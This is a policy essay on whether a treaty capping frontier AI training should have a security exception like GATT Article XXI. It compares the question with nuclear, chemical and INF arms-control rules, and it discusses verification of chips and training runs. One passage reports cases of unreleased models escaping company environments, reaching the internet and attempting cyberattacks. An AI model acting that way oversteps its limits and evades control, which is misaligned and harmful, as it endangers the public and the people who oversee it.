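In 2026 most leading American developers supply the military directly. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents about these deals that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", intelligence and logistics. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft also have defence contracts.

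In May 2026 the War Department, formerly the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks. The department said it wanted to make the American military an "AI-first fighting force", and that more than 1.3 million of its people had used GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, in five months.

Soldiers and civilians largely use the same families of models. By the end of August, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offered Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that users of Maven, a military AI system, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

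Anthropic was missing from the May agreements because it had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic is fighting in court. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), its contract does rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits apply to how the military uses a model and don't affect how large a model the company may train or how carefully it must do so.

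A government could therefore argue that nearly every large American training run indirectly supplies a military. Ikeda's reading of the GATT gives some reasons to resist this argument. On that reading, the purpose of the trade must be military supply, and it isn't enough that an army might use the product. Otherwise the clause would cover American cotton, since some army will make it into uniforms. The measure must also be "primarily aimed at" military supply (or at preventing it), a phrase Ikeda borrows from rulings on Article XX. A laboratory whose customers are mostly office workers would struggle to show this.

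Ikeda's other three criteria give mixed results for AI, so a panel could rule either way. The first is how likely the goods are to reach a military, which is close to certain when a company has a contract to supply one with its latest models. The second is how much the item could change the military balance, and Ikeda's example of a very sensitive item is a high-level supercomputer. The third is whether the item has few civilian uses, and a general-purpose model plainly has many.

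A panel can more easily separate military from civilian use of physical goods because it can count them. Ikeda notes that Japan's steel plan for 1939 allocated 1.43 million tons to the army and navy and 1.27 million to general civilian users, whereas defence took only 3% of American steel in 2010. The arbitrators in the Indian satellite case likewise divided the radio spectrum into military and civilian shares. Nobody can divide a training run that way because the whole model serves both military and civilian users, so a panel would have to exempt all of the run or none of it.

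If the panel looked mainly at the contract, governments would soon learn to sign one before training began. A would then win the case about the ordinary commercial laboratory, just as it wins the one about its defence ministry.

### Exempt programmes that justify each other

Suppose B responds to A's model by starting an exempt programme at a civilian research institute. The institute has no military customers, so B can't use (ii) and instead cites an emergency under (iii). It says that A's programme threatens it and that relations have become dangerously tense. A panel that used the 2019 definition might well agree, since heightened tension can count as an emergency and a rival's military AI affects B's defence interests.

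If the tension is real, it wouldn't help A to reply that B is exaggerating the threat for its own purposes. Nor would it help B's neighbours to complain that A started it, because the 2019 panel held that responsibility for an emergency is irrelevant. A could then cite B's programme to justify training a second, larger model. Each new programme would strengthen the other government's case for its own, even if both governments are sincere.

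Even if A has no secret programme, B's suspicion that it does could lead to threats, sanctions and military alerts. A panel could observe all of these, and the emergency would be objectively real.

The Hong Kong panel's stricter definition, a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, would rule out many of these claims, because two countries can compete over AI for years without coming close to a breakdown. A drafter who wanted to prevent the cycle would prefer it. But it would not limit claims about programmes that qualify as military supply, so it would mostly constrain countries whose AI industry is separate from their armed forces.

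Some evidence from 2026 suggests that security measures in one country encourage AI development in others, even among allies. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company suspended everyone's access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that such moves push other governments to seek their own models. It mentions a plan by British companies, including the arms manufacturers BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The companies probably began planning before the June order, so the order is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

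Analysts in China also watch what the Pentagon buys. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) examined the American agreements for classified networks less than six weeks after the announcement. An academic commentary is very different from a government decision to build something in response, but it suggests that an openly announced programme would get attention quickly.

### The information clause and inspections

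Paragraph (a) of the illustration lets a state withhold information. The words "it considers" apply to the whole paragraph, and no list of circumstances limits them.

In a trade dispute, secrecy mostly hides a government's reasons. Ukraine knew that its trucks could no longer cross the border, whether or not Russia explained why. But a training run happens inside a building, and other states may learn about it only from inspectors. If A can turn inspectors away under paragraph (a), B may never discover a violation to bring before a panel. Paragraph (a) could therefore do more damage to the agreement than paragraph (b), although governments have argued much less about it.

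The 2019 panel left open whether a state can use paragraph (a) to avoid explaining itself under paragraph (b). Ikeda suggests that when a security claim looks plainly unreasonable, a panel should presume bad faith, ask the state for a fuller explanation, and treat a refusal based on paragraph (a) as an abuse. This would be a sensible rule for trade, but it would come too late for AI because a panel could apply it only to a training run that somebody had already found.

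The close ties between developers and the military give governments more secrets to protect inside commercial laboratories. Biddle reports that all four 2025 contracts provide for information to pass in both directions. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department also plans a working group with the leading laboratories and cloud companies. A government could say, often truthfully, that a company's records and servers contain classified material. If a laboratory trained its civilian and military models in the same data centre, secrecy about one military model could keep inspectors away from all the others.

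Even without a treaty, outsiders learn about this work slowly. The companies signed their contracts in July 2025, and the papers became public, heavily redacted, in September 2026 after a lawsuit. By then the government had released only one contract for work on classified networks. The United States has a freedom of information law and a press willing to use it, and a foreign inspector could expect less cooperation than an American journalist. RUSI also reports that an American executive order from June 2026 uses a classified threshold to define which models the government wants to see before their release. A treaty limit has to be public if other countries are to check it, so governments would have to give up their new habit of keeping such thresholds secret.

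### Review after the training

Ukraine's case against Russia took almost 31 months from the request for consultations to the panel's report, and most of that time went to ordinary procedure.

A laboratory can train a model in a fraction of that time. If a large run takes three months, A could finish ten in a row before the panel ruled on the first. By then the armed forces would also be using the resulting models. GenAI.mil's growth gives an idea of how quickly military use can spread.

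Removing a model that people rely on takes time, even when the government wants it gone. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic early in 2026. In September, Michael said that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. A government that had just lost a case but still thought it was right would presumably move more slowly.

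Trade remedies would also work poorly for AI models. A state that loses a dispute over a tariff can abolish it, and exporters can start selling again. If A loses a dispute over its model, it can delete the file, but B has no reliable way of knowing that nobody kept a copy. If the model has already caused a catastrophe, a ruling cannot undo the harm.

Review would still be of some use. Most oversized models would probably not cause a catastrophe in their first 31 months, and a ruling against the first training run might prevent later ones. But a panel that rules after the fact can protect the agreement only against breaches that are repeated or long-lasting, as most trade measures are.

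### How two exempt programmes could outweigh the limit

A small calculation shows why a few exemptions could matter so much. Its numbers are all invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose governments agree to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year. Ten projects comply, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in a given year, so their combined risk is already at the limit, at about 1 in 10,000. Two states also run exempt programmes with larger models and less outside checking, and each programme has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe.

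If the projects fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is one minus the chance that none does:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰ × (1 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.0021

That is 0.21% a year, about 21 times the limit. Over ten years the total is about 2%, compared with 0.1% if everyone had complied. The two exempt programmes account for about 95% of the total, so making the other ten projects perfectly safe would only reduce the annual total to 0.20%.

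The result depends heavily on how dangerous the exempt programmes are. The next table changes that number and keeps everything else the same.

| Annual risk from each exempt programme | Total annual risk | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.21% | 21 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.012% | 1.2 times |

In the last row, the exempt programmes are as safe as the others, so the exemption hardly matters. The case against an Article XXI-style clause therefore depends on exempt programmes being considerably more dangerous than the others. That is an assumption, though a plausible one, because a state would invoke the clause to train larger models than the agreement allows and might also keep inspectors out.

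The formula also assumes that projects fail independently. If several projects used the same flawed method, their failures would tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be somewhat lower than the formula gives. But two programmes racing each other may both cut corners, so the 1 in 1,000 could itself rise when the second programme starts.

If two of a trade agreement's twelve members impose tariffs in the name of security, the other ten can still trade with each other, and the damage is roughly proportional to the trade affected. Under an AI agreement, a catastrophe in one exempt programme could harm people in all twelve countries, including those that complied fully.

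### Reasons to expect less harm

The GATT's history gives some grounds for optimism. Kho and colleagues discuss just five episodes involving Article XXI between 1949 and 1982, including Sweden's quota on shoes. Governments could have abused the clause much more than they did, and perhaps they would treat an AI clause with the same caution.

The comparison with trade depends on why governments held back from using the exception. Trade restrictions are visible, so a government that stretches the exception can expect others to copy it. An AI programme may stay secret, at least for a while, so its government would have less reason to fear imitation. An AI agreement could also withstand fewer abuses than the GATT, which survived a number of doubtful security claims. Two exempt programmes might be enough to defeat the agreement's purpose.

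Exempt programmes may also be rare, because armed forces depend on commercial developers. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The 2025 contracts were for prototypes built by existing companies, and the published details do not describe a separate military model larger than the commercial ones. If governments only adapted models that companies had trained within the limit, they would have nothing to exempt. An agreement could change this, because a larger model would be more valuable to an army if everyone else's models were limited.

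Classified networks and vetted staff might make it harder for criminals or a rival to steal a model from a military programme than from a commercial one, which would remove one route to catastrophe. These protections do less to stop a model from behaving in ways its developers didn't intend. Military customers may also want fewer safeguards of some kinds. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Safeguards built for the public may therefore not carry over to military models. A low refusal rate doesn't show that a model is likely to escape control, though, and soldiers have good reasons to want a model that answers questions about explosives.

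The best reason for optimism is that a government's own AI accidents would harm it. A tariff mainly hurts foreign exporters, but a dangerous model in a defence ministry's data centre would first threaten the ministry's networks and the country's citizens. The Pentagon evidently thinks about this, because the contracts that The Intercept obtained require the companies to supply "risk forecasting" about coming models so that the military can avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts the contracts' claim that the companies are good at such forecasting.

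Fear of an accident would restrain a government most when it felt safe from its rivals. If A's leaders believed that B was about to gain a decisive military advantage, they might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster as the smaller danger. They would also consider mainly the harm to their own country, although people everywhere would share the risk.

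## How do arms-control treaties handle military secrets and vital interests?

The main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have no clause like Article XXI. A state cannot stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and build a nuclear bomb, even if it considers one necessary for its security. Instead, these treaties let a state leave openly, use uranium for military purposes other than bombs, or keep some secrets from inspectors. Governments have stretched all three provisions, but none lets a state keep a treaty's benefits while doing what the treaty bans.

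| | What the state decides alone | What other members learn | What stays under inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security exception (Article XXI) | Its security interests and what is necessary to protect them | Often only what they find out for themselves | Nothing, since the GATT has no inspectors |
| Supreme-interests clause | Whether extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk | That it is leaving, when and why | Nothing, once it has left |
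| Military use of nuclear material | Whether to use the material this way | How much material is outside inspection | All of its peaceful nuclear activities |
| Managed access | Which secrets to ask inspectors to avoid | Whether the site contains banned weapons | The site, within negotiated limits |

### Leaving under the supreme-interests clause

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognizes five nuclear powers, the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X lets a member withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and state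 which events led to its decision.

Like "considers" in Article XXI, the word "decides" in the NPT's withdrawal clause lets the state judge for itself, in this case whether events are extraordinary and threaten its supreme interests. The requirement that the events relate to the treaty's subject seems more open to outside review, since a fishing dispute plainly wouldn't qualify, but the NPT names no court to review it. The Security Council can still impose sanctions on a state that has left lawfully, because its power to do so depends on a threat to peace, not on a breach of the treaty.

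Unlike a state that claims an exception and says it is still complying, a state that withdraws admits that it will stop. Its neighbours therefore know from the date of the notice what they can no longer count on. The withdrawing state also gives up its claim to other members' help with civil nuclear power.

Withdrawal, unlike an exception, can end inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and material accounting, together called safeguards, to check that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the IAEA's model agreement, safeguards last only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so inspectors lose their right of access when the other members would most like to know what the state is doing.

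North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors' measurements suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. In March it gave three months' notice of withdrawal, citing the IAEA's demand and joint American and South Korean military exercises. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

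On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived the old notice and announced that it would be out of the NPT the next day. This was a poor legal argument, because the three-month notice period is supposed to give other members time to respond to the events that the state cites, and North Korea was now citing different events, including American threats. NPT members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. North Korea also said then that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons, but it tested one in October 2006.

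The Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718, within a week of North Korea's nuclear test. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but admit that the sanctions did not stop North Korea. The Council had done very little in the three years and nine months between the withdrawal and the test, even though the withdrawal gave other governments plenty of warning. A more serious flaw is that North Korea could keep the reactor fuel and expertise it had acquired as a member after it left.

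The United States used a similar clause to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The American government concluded that Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice and suspended its own obligations. No court ruled on whether the missile broke the treaty, and the United States didn't need a ruling to withdraw. On 18 August, sixteen days after leaving, it tested a ground-launched missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. A two-party treaty has little effect once one party leaves, and the same would be true of an AI agreement that rested mainly on the United States and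 China.

Open withdrawal would be useful in an AI agreement because it would alert other countries, but they might have little time to respond. North Korea took years to separate plutonium and build a device. A state leaving an AI agreement would be more like the United States in 2019, which already had its engineers, equipment and designs ready. If it already owned large data centres, it could start an oversized training run on the day it left and finish within months.

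A departing state might also start early. Separating plutonium releases a radioactive gas that other countries can sometimes detect, and seismometers around the world recorded North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. A finished AI model gives off no such signal, which is why MIRI's drafts make a departing state give up its chips during the notice period. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger methods, such as chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. A state would then be unable to leave with everything it had built up as a member, as North Korea did.

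### Uranium for submarines

The NPT forbids most of its members to make nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid their armed forces to use nuclear energy. Its safeguards cover "all peaceful nuclear activities", and a military submarine's reactor is neither a peaceful use nor an explosive. Italy and the Netherlands were interested in nuclear-powered vessels when governments negotiated the treaty in the 1960s.

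VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, explains how the IAEA dealt with this gap. A committee of its board, known as Committee 22, worked out what the safeguards agreements should contain. Because the NPT did not prohibit military uses other than explosives, the Director General's opening paper already included language on leaving such material out of safeguards. The result was paragraph 14 of the model agreement, which sets out a procedure:

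1. The state informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that the use will not break any separate promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into weapons while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
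4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

Paragraph 14 is in one respect even more generous than Article XXI, because the state doesn't have to claim an emergency or show that it needs a submarine. The IAEA has to agree to each arrangement, but only to matters such as timing and reporting, and its agreement must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". In return, the state has to announce what it is doing and account for the material. The exemption covers inspections but not the ban on weapons.

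Either the state or the IAEA can take most disputes between them over interpretation to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Other countries cannot. If urgent action is needed to verify that safeguarded material has not gone into weapons, the IAEA's board can call on the state to act at once, even while a dispute is under way. A WTO panel has no comparable power. A similar power would suit an AI agreement, because training could be over long before a ruling.

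The arrangement is weakest while the fuel is at sea. Suppose a submarine reactor holds 500 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched fuel. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as its rough measure of what one bomb requires, so a state that held back 5% of the fuel would have enough for a bomb. Some reactors run for more than thirty years without refuelling. Unless the arrangement provides for other checks, the IAEA might have to wait that long to measure the returned fuel.

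### Australia, Brazil and the countries behind them

No state appears to have completed an arrangement under paragraph 14. Canada planned a nuclear submarine fleet in 1987 but cancelled it two years later. Australia may be the first. Under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States, it intends to buy American submarines and later build its own with British help. The submarines' reactors use highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs.

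China has repeatedly put the plan on the agenda of the IAEA's board. It objects to nuclear powers giving weapons-grade material to a country without nuclear weapons, and wants all IAEA members to have a say in the arrangement. Britain replied for the three partners in FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It said that the NPT permits transfers of material at any level of enrichment if they are not for weapons and respect safeguards, and that the model agreement provides for naval propulsion. It also called China's agenda item politically motivated.

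The text favours the partners on whether Australia may do this at all, since paragraph 14 refers to military activity and sets no limit on enrichment. The procedure is less clear. The partners say that the IAEA's staff should negotiate with Australia in confidence and that the arrangement will then go to the board "for appropriate action". That phrase leaves open whether the board could reject it, and the model agreement requires the agreement of "the Agency" without specifying which part. China has strategic reasons to dislike Australian submarines, but other governments also have a fair interest in the details, because the first arrangement will probably serve as a model for later ones.

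Australia's own case is fairly reassuring. The country is due to receive its reactors as sealed units, and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme. Removing uranium from a sealed reactor and making a bomb with it would be slow and hard to hide.

Brazil is a harder case because it enriches its own uranium. It has worked on a nuclear-powered submarine for decades, and in 2022 it asked the IAEA to begin talks on how to treat the fuel. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, has its own version of paragraph 14 that explicitly mentions submarines. Brazilian uranium passes through an enrichment plant and a fuel factory before it reaches a submarine. If the military activity begins when the uranium enters the fuel factory, safeguards could stop while workers are still handling loose material, which is much easier to steal than fuel in a sealed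 reactor. Under the model text, safeguards are off "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity", which suggests a narrow reading but doesn't specify where the activity starts. However, Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium, which it would have to enrich further to make a bomb.

In 2021 the head of the IAEA warned that AUKUS could set a precedent for other countries, as PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021) reported. South Korea now plans to have nuclear-powered submarines by the mid-2030s. *The U.S. ally getting nuclear submarines with no AUKUS deal* (Dingwall, 2026) reports that South Korea had wanted them for twenty years, but the United States refused because of the proliferation risk until President Trump agreed in October 2025. South Korea's ambition therefore predates AUKUS, though AUKUS must have made it harder for the United States to keep refusing. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation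 News September 15, 2026* (2026) features a study by Jamie Kwong of how Australia, South Korea and Japan are pursuing these submarines.

An AI agreement could borrow this kind of exemption, which a state has to declare and measure. A defence ministry might tell inspectors that 5,000 chips will run military models for two years and promise that nobody will use them for training above the limit. It could keep the models secret, but the exemption would not permit it to build a larger one. Under the adapted Article XXI clause in the previous section, by contrast, supplying the military was itself a reason to exceed the limit.

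The comparison fails once the chips are no longer monitored. Turning submarine fuel into a weapon takes chemical processing and probably some more enrichment, but an operator can switch chips from running a model to training one by loading different software. During a one-weekend exemption, 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's proposed training limit. Counting the chips afterwards would not help much, because all of them could return to the monitored site while the army kept the model they had trained. An AI version of paragraph 14 would therefore need some monitoring throughout the exempt period, which the nuclear version lets a state avoid.

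### Chemical weapons and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. They promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, possess or use chemical weapons, and may not attach reservations to its articles. The convention has no security exception, but a member may withdraw with 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the convention's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests.

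Armed forces still need toxic chemicals for some purposes, and the Chemical Weapons Convention defines its ban to allow those uses. A military can use a poisonous rocket fuel because it isn't using the fuel to poison anyone. It can also make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes, but the country must declare where it makes the most dangerous chemicals and can never hold more than a tonne of them in total for all permitted purposes. The cap matters more than the purpose, because a tonne of nerve agent is dangerous whatever the reason for making it. A drafter of an AI agreement could similarly permit a small, declared amount of risky work for defence against hostile AI.

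The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. According to Tucker's 2001 assessment, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the inspected state cannot block it alone. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the convention's but reverse this rule, requiring consensus before an inspection can begin.

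Managed access protects secrets once the inspectors arrive. The host negotiates with them over what they may see. The host may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. It may also limit chemical tests to checking whether a sample contains the listed chemicals or their breakdown products. But if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

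Suppose inspectors suspect that a missile factory is hiding nerve agent. The host state can cover the missiles with sheets, admit a single inspector, and let that inspector test the air only for nerve agents. The inspector can then find out whether there is nerve agent in the room without learning anything about the missiles' guidance system. Under Article XXI(a), by contrast, a state that considers the room secret does not have to tell anyone what is in it.

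Host governments have interpreted these limits in their own favour. Tucker reports that by 2001 governments were citing secrecy to keep inspectors away from plant records during routine visits, and could insist on copying everything in the inspectors' notebooks and laptops. American officials defined the boundaries of chemical plants so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm that no banned chemicals were present. Six countries, including China, Russia and India, argued that a member had to exhaust all consultations before it could ask for a challenge inspection, although the treaty does not require this.

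No member had asked for a challenge inspection by then, and none appears to have taken place since. The United States publicly accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons but never requested a challenge inspection. Tucker suggests that it may have feared exposing its intelligence sources or facing a retaliatory inspection on its own territory. The convention's strongest tool for settling an accusation is therefore untested, and nobody knows how managed access would work at a military site whose owner was hiding something.

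Having no inspections is worse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no verification provisions, according to U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### The American power to refuse an inspection

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention left out a security exception, but Congress added one to American law. Under a 1998 act, the president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". This provision, headed "National security exception" in the U.S. Code, is almost entirely self-judging, and the president needs to find only that a threat is possible.

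The act does not change the United States' obligations to other members, because a state can't use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's 2003 report *Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the convention has no provision for refusing an inspection and that critics thought a refusal could put the United States in breach. Before the act passed, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that a power to refuse inspections "directly contradicts" the American promise to accept challenge inspections. Supporters of the act wanted to protect military and commercial secrets, but managed access was already supposed to protect them.

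Tucker calls the president's power to refuse an inspection the most damaging of three exemptions in the American legislation. The others forbid inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad and sharply limit the number of plants open to routine inspection. By 2001, India and Russia had taken steps to copy the American provisions. Tucker also feared that a country like Iran might refuse an inspection and cite the American law, which would weaken any American objection. He suggested that President George W. Bush promise not to use the power, so that the United States could demand an inspection elsewhere without inviting the same refusal.

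There have apparently been no challenge inspections for a president to refuse, so the harm so far has come from the example the United States set. Other members did push back when it was three years late in declaring its chemical plants. European countries, which had been taking most of the industry inspections in the meantime, refused in 1999 to accept more until the United States complied. The American declaration arrived in May 2000. Tucker attributes the delay mainly to the legislation and a quarrel between agencies, so the European refusal may not have been decisive, but it shows that members can respond to a powerful state's special treatment by withholding their own cooperation.

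According to Tucker, the Clinton administration accepted the exemptions as part of a deal with Senate leaders to get the convention ratified. Similarly, even if negotiators kept every security exception out of an AI treaty, a legislature could write one into the law that implements it.

Managed access is the most promising of these arrangements for AI, because it lets inspectors check only whether a set of chips has trained a model above the computing limit. That limit is the same for a chatbot and a targeting system, so inspectors don't have to decide whether the work is civilian or military. The IAEA can examine sensitive documents about a plant's design on the state's premises instead of taking a copy away, and inspectors could read training code in the same way.

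Chip use is harder to verify than chemical weapons activity. Nerve agents leave traces that a host may struggle to remove, whereas the record of what a chip did is mostly in logs that its owner controls. The treaty draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists several ways to address this, including tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and rerunning a declared computation at the agency's facility to see whether the results match. An army might accept cameras and power meters at its sites, but rerunning a computation would require it to hand over the program and data it wants to protect.

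Inspectors would also need access sooner. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. In that time, 10,000 H100s could do several times as much training computation as MIRI's limit permits, and someone could carry the finished model out on a pocket-sized drive. The chips would be much harder to move, so inspectors who got in too late to find the model could still find an undeclared data centre.

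### Why these treaties could do without an exception

The lack of a security exception in the nuclear and chemical treaties is weaker evidence than it looks, because the strongest states gave up little. The NPT lets the five nuclear powers keep their arsenals. The United States had decided to get rid of its chemical weapons before it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had little need for an exception to protect them. Tucker recounts that Congress ordered the destruction of the stockpile in 1985, and that the first President Bush renounced the use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation, in 1991. But American and Chinese leaders want frontier AI, and many of their officials consider it vital to national security.

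The INF Treaty is a better precedent, because both superpowers gave up modern missiles that they valued. They destroyed 2,692 of them, and the treaty stayed in force for 31 years with a right to withdraw but no security exception. Each side sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, and both could use satellites to check whether new ones were deployed. This suggests that rivals can do without an exception if they can check on each other and leave when they think the other is cheating. An AI agreement could easily include a right to withdraw, but checking compliance would be hard, because a hidden training run is much more difficult to see from a satellite than a missile on a truck.

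## Can the exemption be narrowed without driving states away?

Drafters can narrow the exemption a great deal by letting a military keep its AI secret but not train a model larger than the agreement otherwise allows. Inspectors would check how much computing a government used, and the government would not have to disclose what the model was for. It is much less certain that the United States and China would accept such a clause, because neither has had to take a position on one.

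### Three positions on a security exception

No government or researcher appears to have published a security exception for an agreement that caps frontier AI, so this account of the main positions relies partly on what their holders say about trade and military AI in general.

On one view, the major powers will not join without a broad self-judging exception. The United States argues for such an exception in trade, but its position on AI is only implied. Fudan University found that a national security memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 keeps responsibility for AI within military and intelligence chains of command. The Biden administration had put more emphasis on testing through civilian institutions and on international norms. A government that prefers to check its military AI internally is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. Even Scher and colleagues, who propose no military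 exemption from their training ban, expect the strongest states to stay out unless the agreement serves their security and their economies.

Some scholars would separate military from civilian AI from the start. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, calls traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence and proposes an "AI cartel" that would make this distinction. Such an agreement could easily leave military AI to each government, although the proposal does not ask for an exemption. Military and civilian AI would also be hard to separate, since soldiers and office workers largely use the same families of models.

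A second view is that a bounded exception can keep the major powers in an agreement and still constrain them. China and the European Union both argued for something like this in Ukraine's trade case against Russia. In the submissions that Weiler and colleagues reprint, China urged the panel to use "extreme caution" and referred to a state's "sole discretion" over its security interests. But China also accepted that the panel could review Russia's claim and that states must invoke the exception in good faith. China, one of the two governments that matter most for AI, has therefore endorsed some review of security claims, at least when another state was making the claim.

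There is little direct evidence that either the United States or China would accept bounds on military AI. According to the American treasury secretary, their presidents reached an understanding in November that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This was an easy promise to make, because generals want to stay in command anyway. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work.

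The third position is that a limit on catastrophic risk must have no exception, because the danger is the same whoever builds the system. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty takes this position by banning "civilian or military" development. MIRI argues that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state's national security. Since the limit exists to protect security, security is a poor reason for breaking it. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

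Recent incidents support this view of the danger. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes cases in which powerful, unreleased models escaped AI companies' closed environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. If a model can do harm before anyone uses it, a defensive purpose doesn't make it safe to train. But governments won't sign unless they believe this, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

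### Changing the grounds for an exemption

An Article XXI-style clause already lists the circumstances in which a state may invoke it, and a drafter could cut that list to action taken "during an armed attack on the Party's territory". A panel can establish whether an attack is under way, so a defence ministry could no longer use a supply contract to justify exceeding the limit in peacetime.

Governments would object that they need better AI in peacetime to deter war. But their armed forces could still run existing models and train new ones within the limit. A worse problem is that a closed list opens the exemption when governments are most hurried and least willing to admit inspectors. Unlike a wartime embargo, which mostly harms the enemy, a wartime training run could harm everyone. So although a closed list is a good way to limit trade restrictions, it is a poor way to limit dangerous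 training.

Another option is to remove "which it considers", so that the clause covers only action "necessary for the protection of essential security interests". A panel could then ask whether a smaller model would have been enough to protect those interests. Fewer states might take part, since the United States left both of the friendship treaties under which the International Court of Justice had decided for itself whether a measure was necessary.

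The change would also fail in the most dangerous case. Suppose state A can prove that state B is training an oversized model. A panel might correctly find that A needs one too, and its ruling would then authorise a second dangerous run. The panel could hardly insist that A ask inspectors to stop B instead if the inspectors had already failed. It is safer to take the training limit out of the necessity test altogether. The words "it considers" can stay where a state's own judgement does less harm, such as in deciding which details of a model to keep secret.

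### A limit that no emergency can lift

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but never the ban on torture. An AI agreement could similarly provide that "no circumstance, including war, justifies training above the absolute limit".

The absolute limit would be a number, so a panel would not have to judge a state's security needs. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps avoid disputes over how to interpret vaguer language. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped US and Soviet underground nuclear weapons tests at 150 kilotons, no matter how important a new warhead seemed.

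A government that expected to lose a war might break the limit anyway. No treaty wording can prevent that, but a clear rule at least makes the breach undeniable and leaves the government's allies without an excuse for helping.

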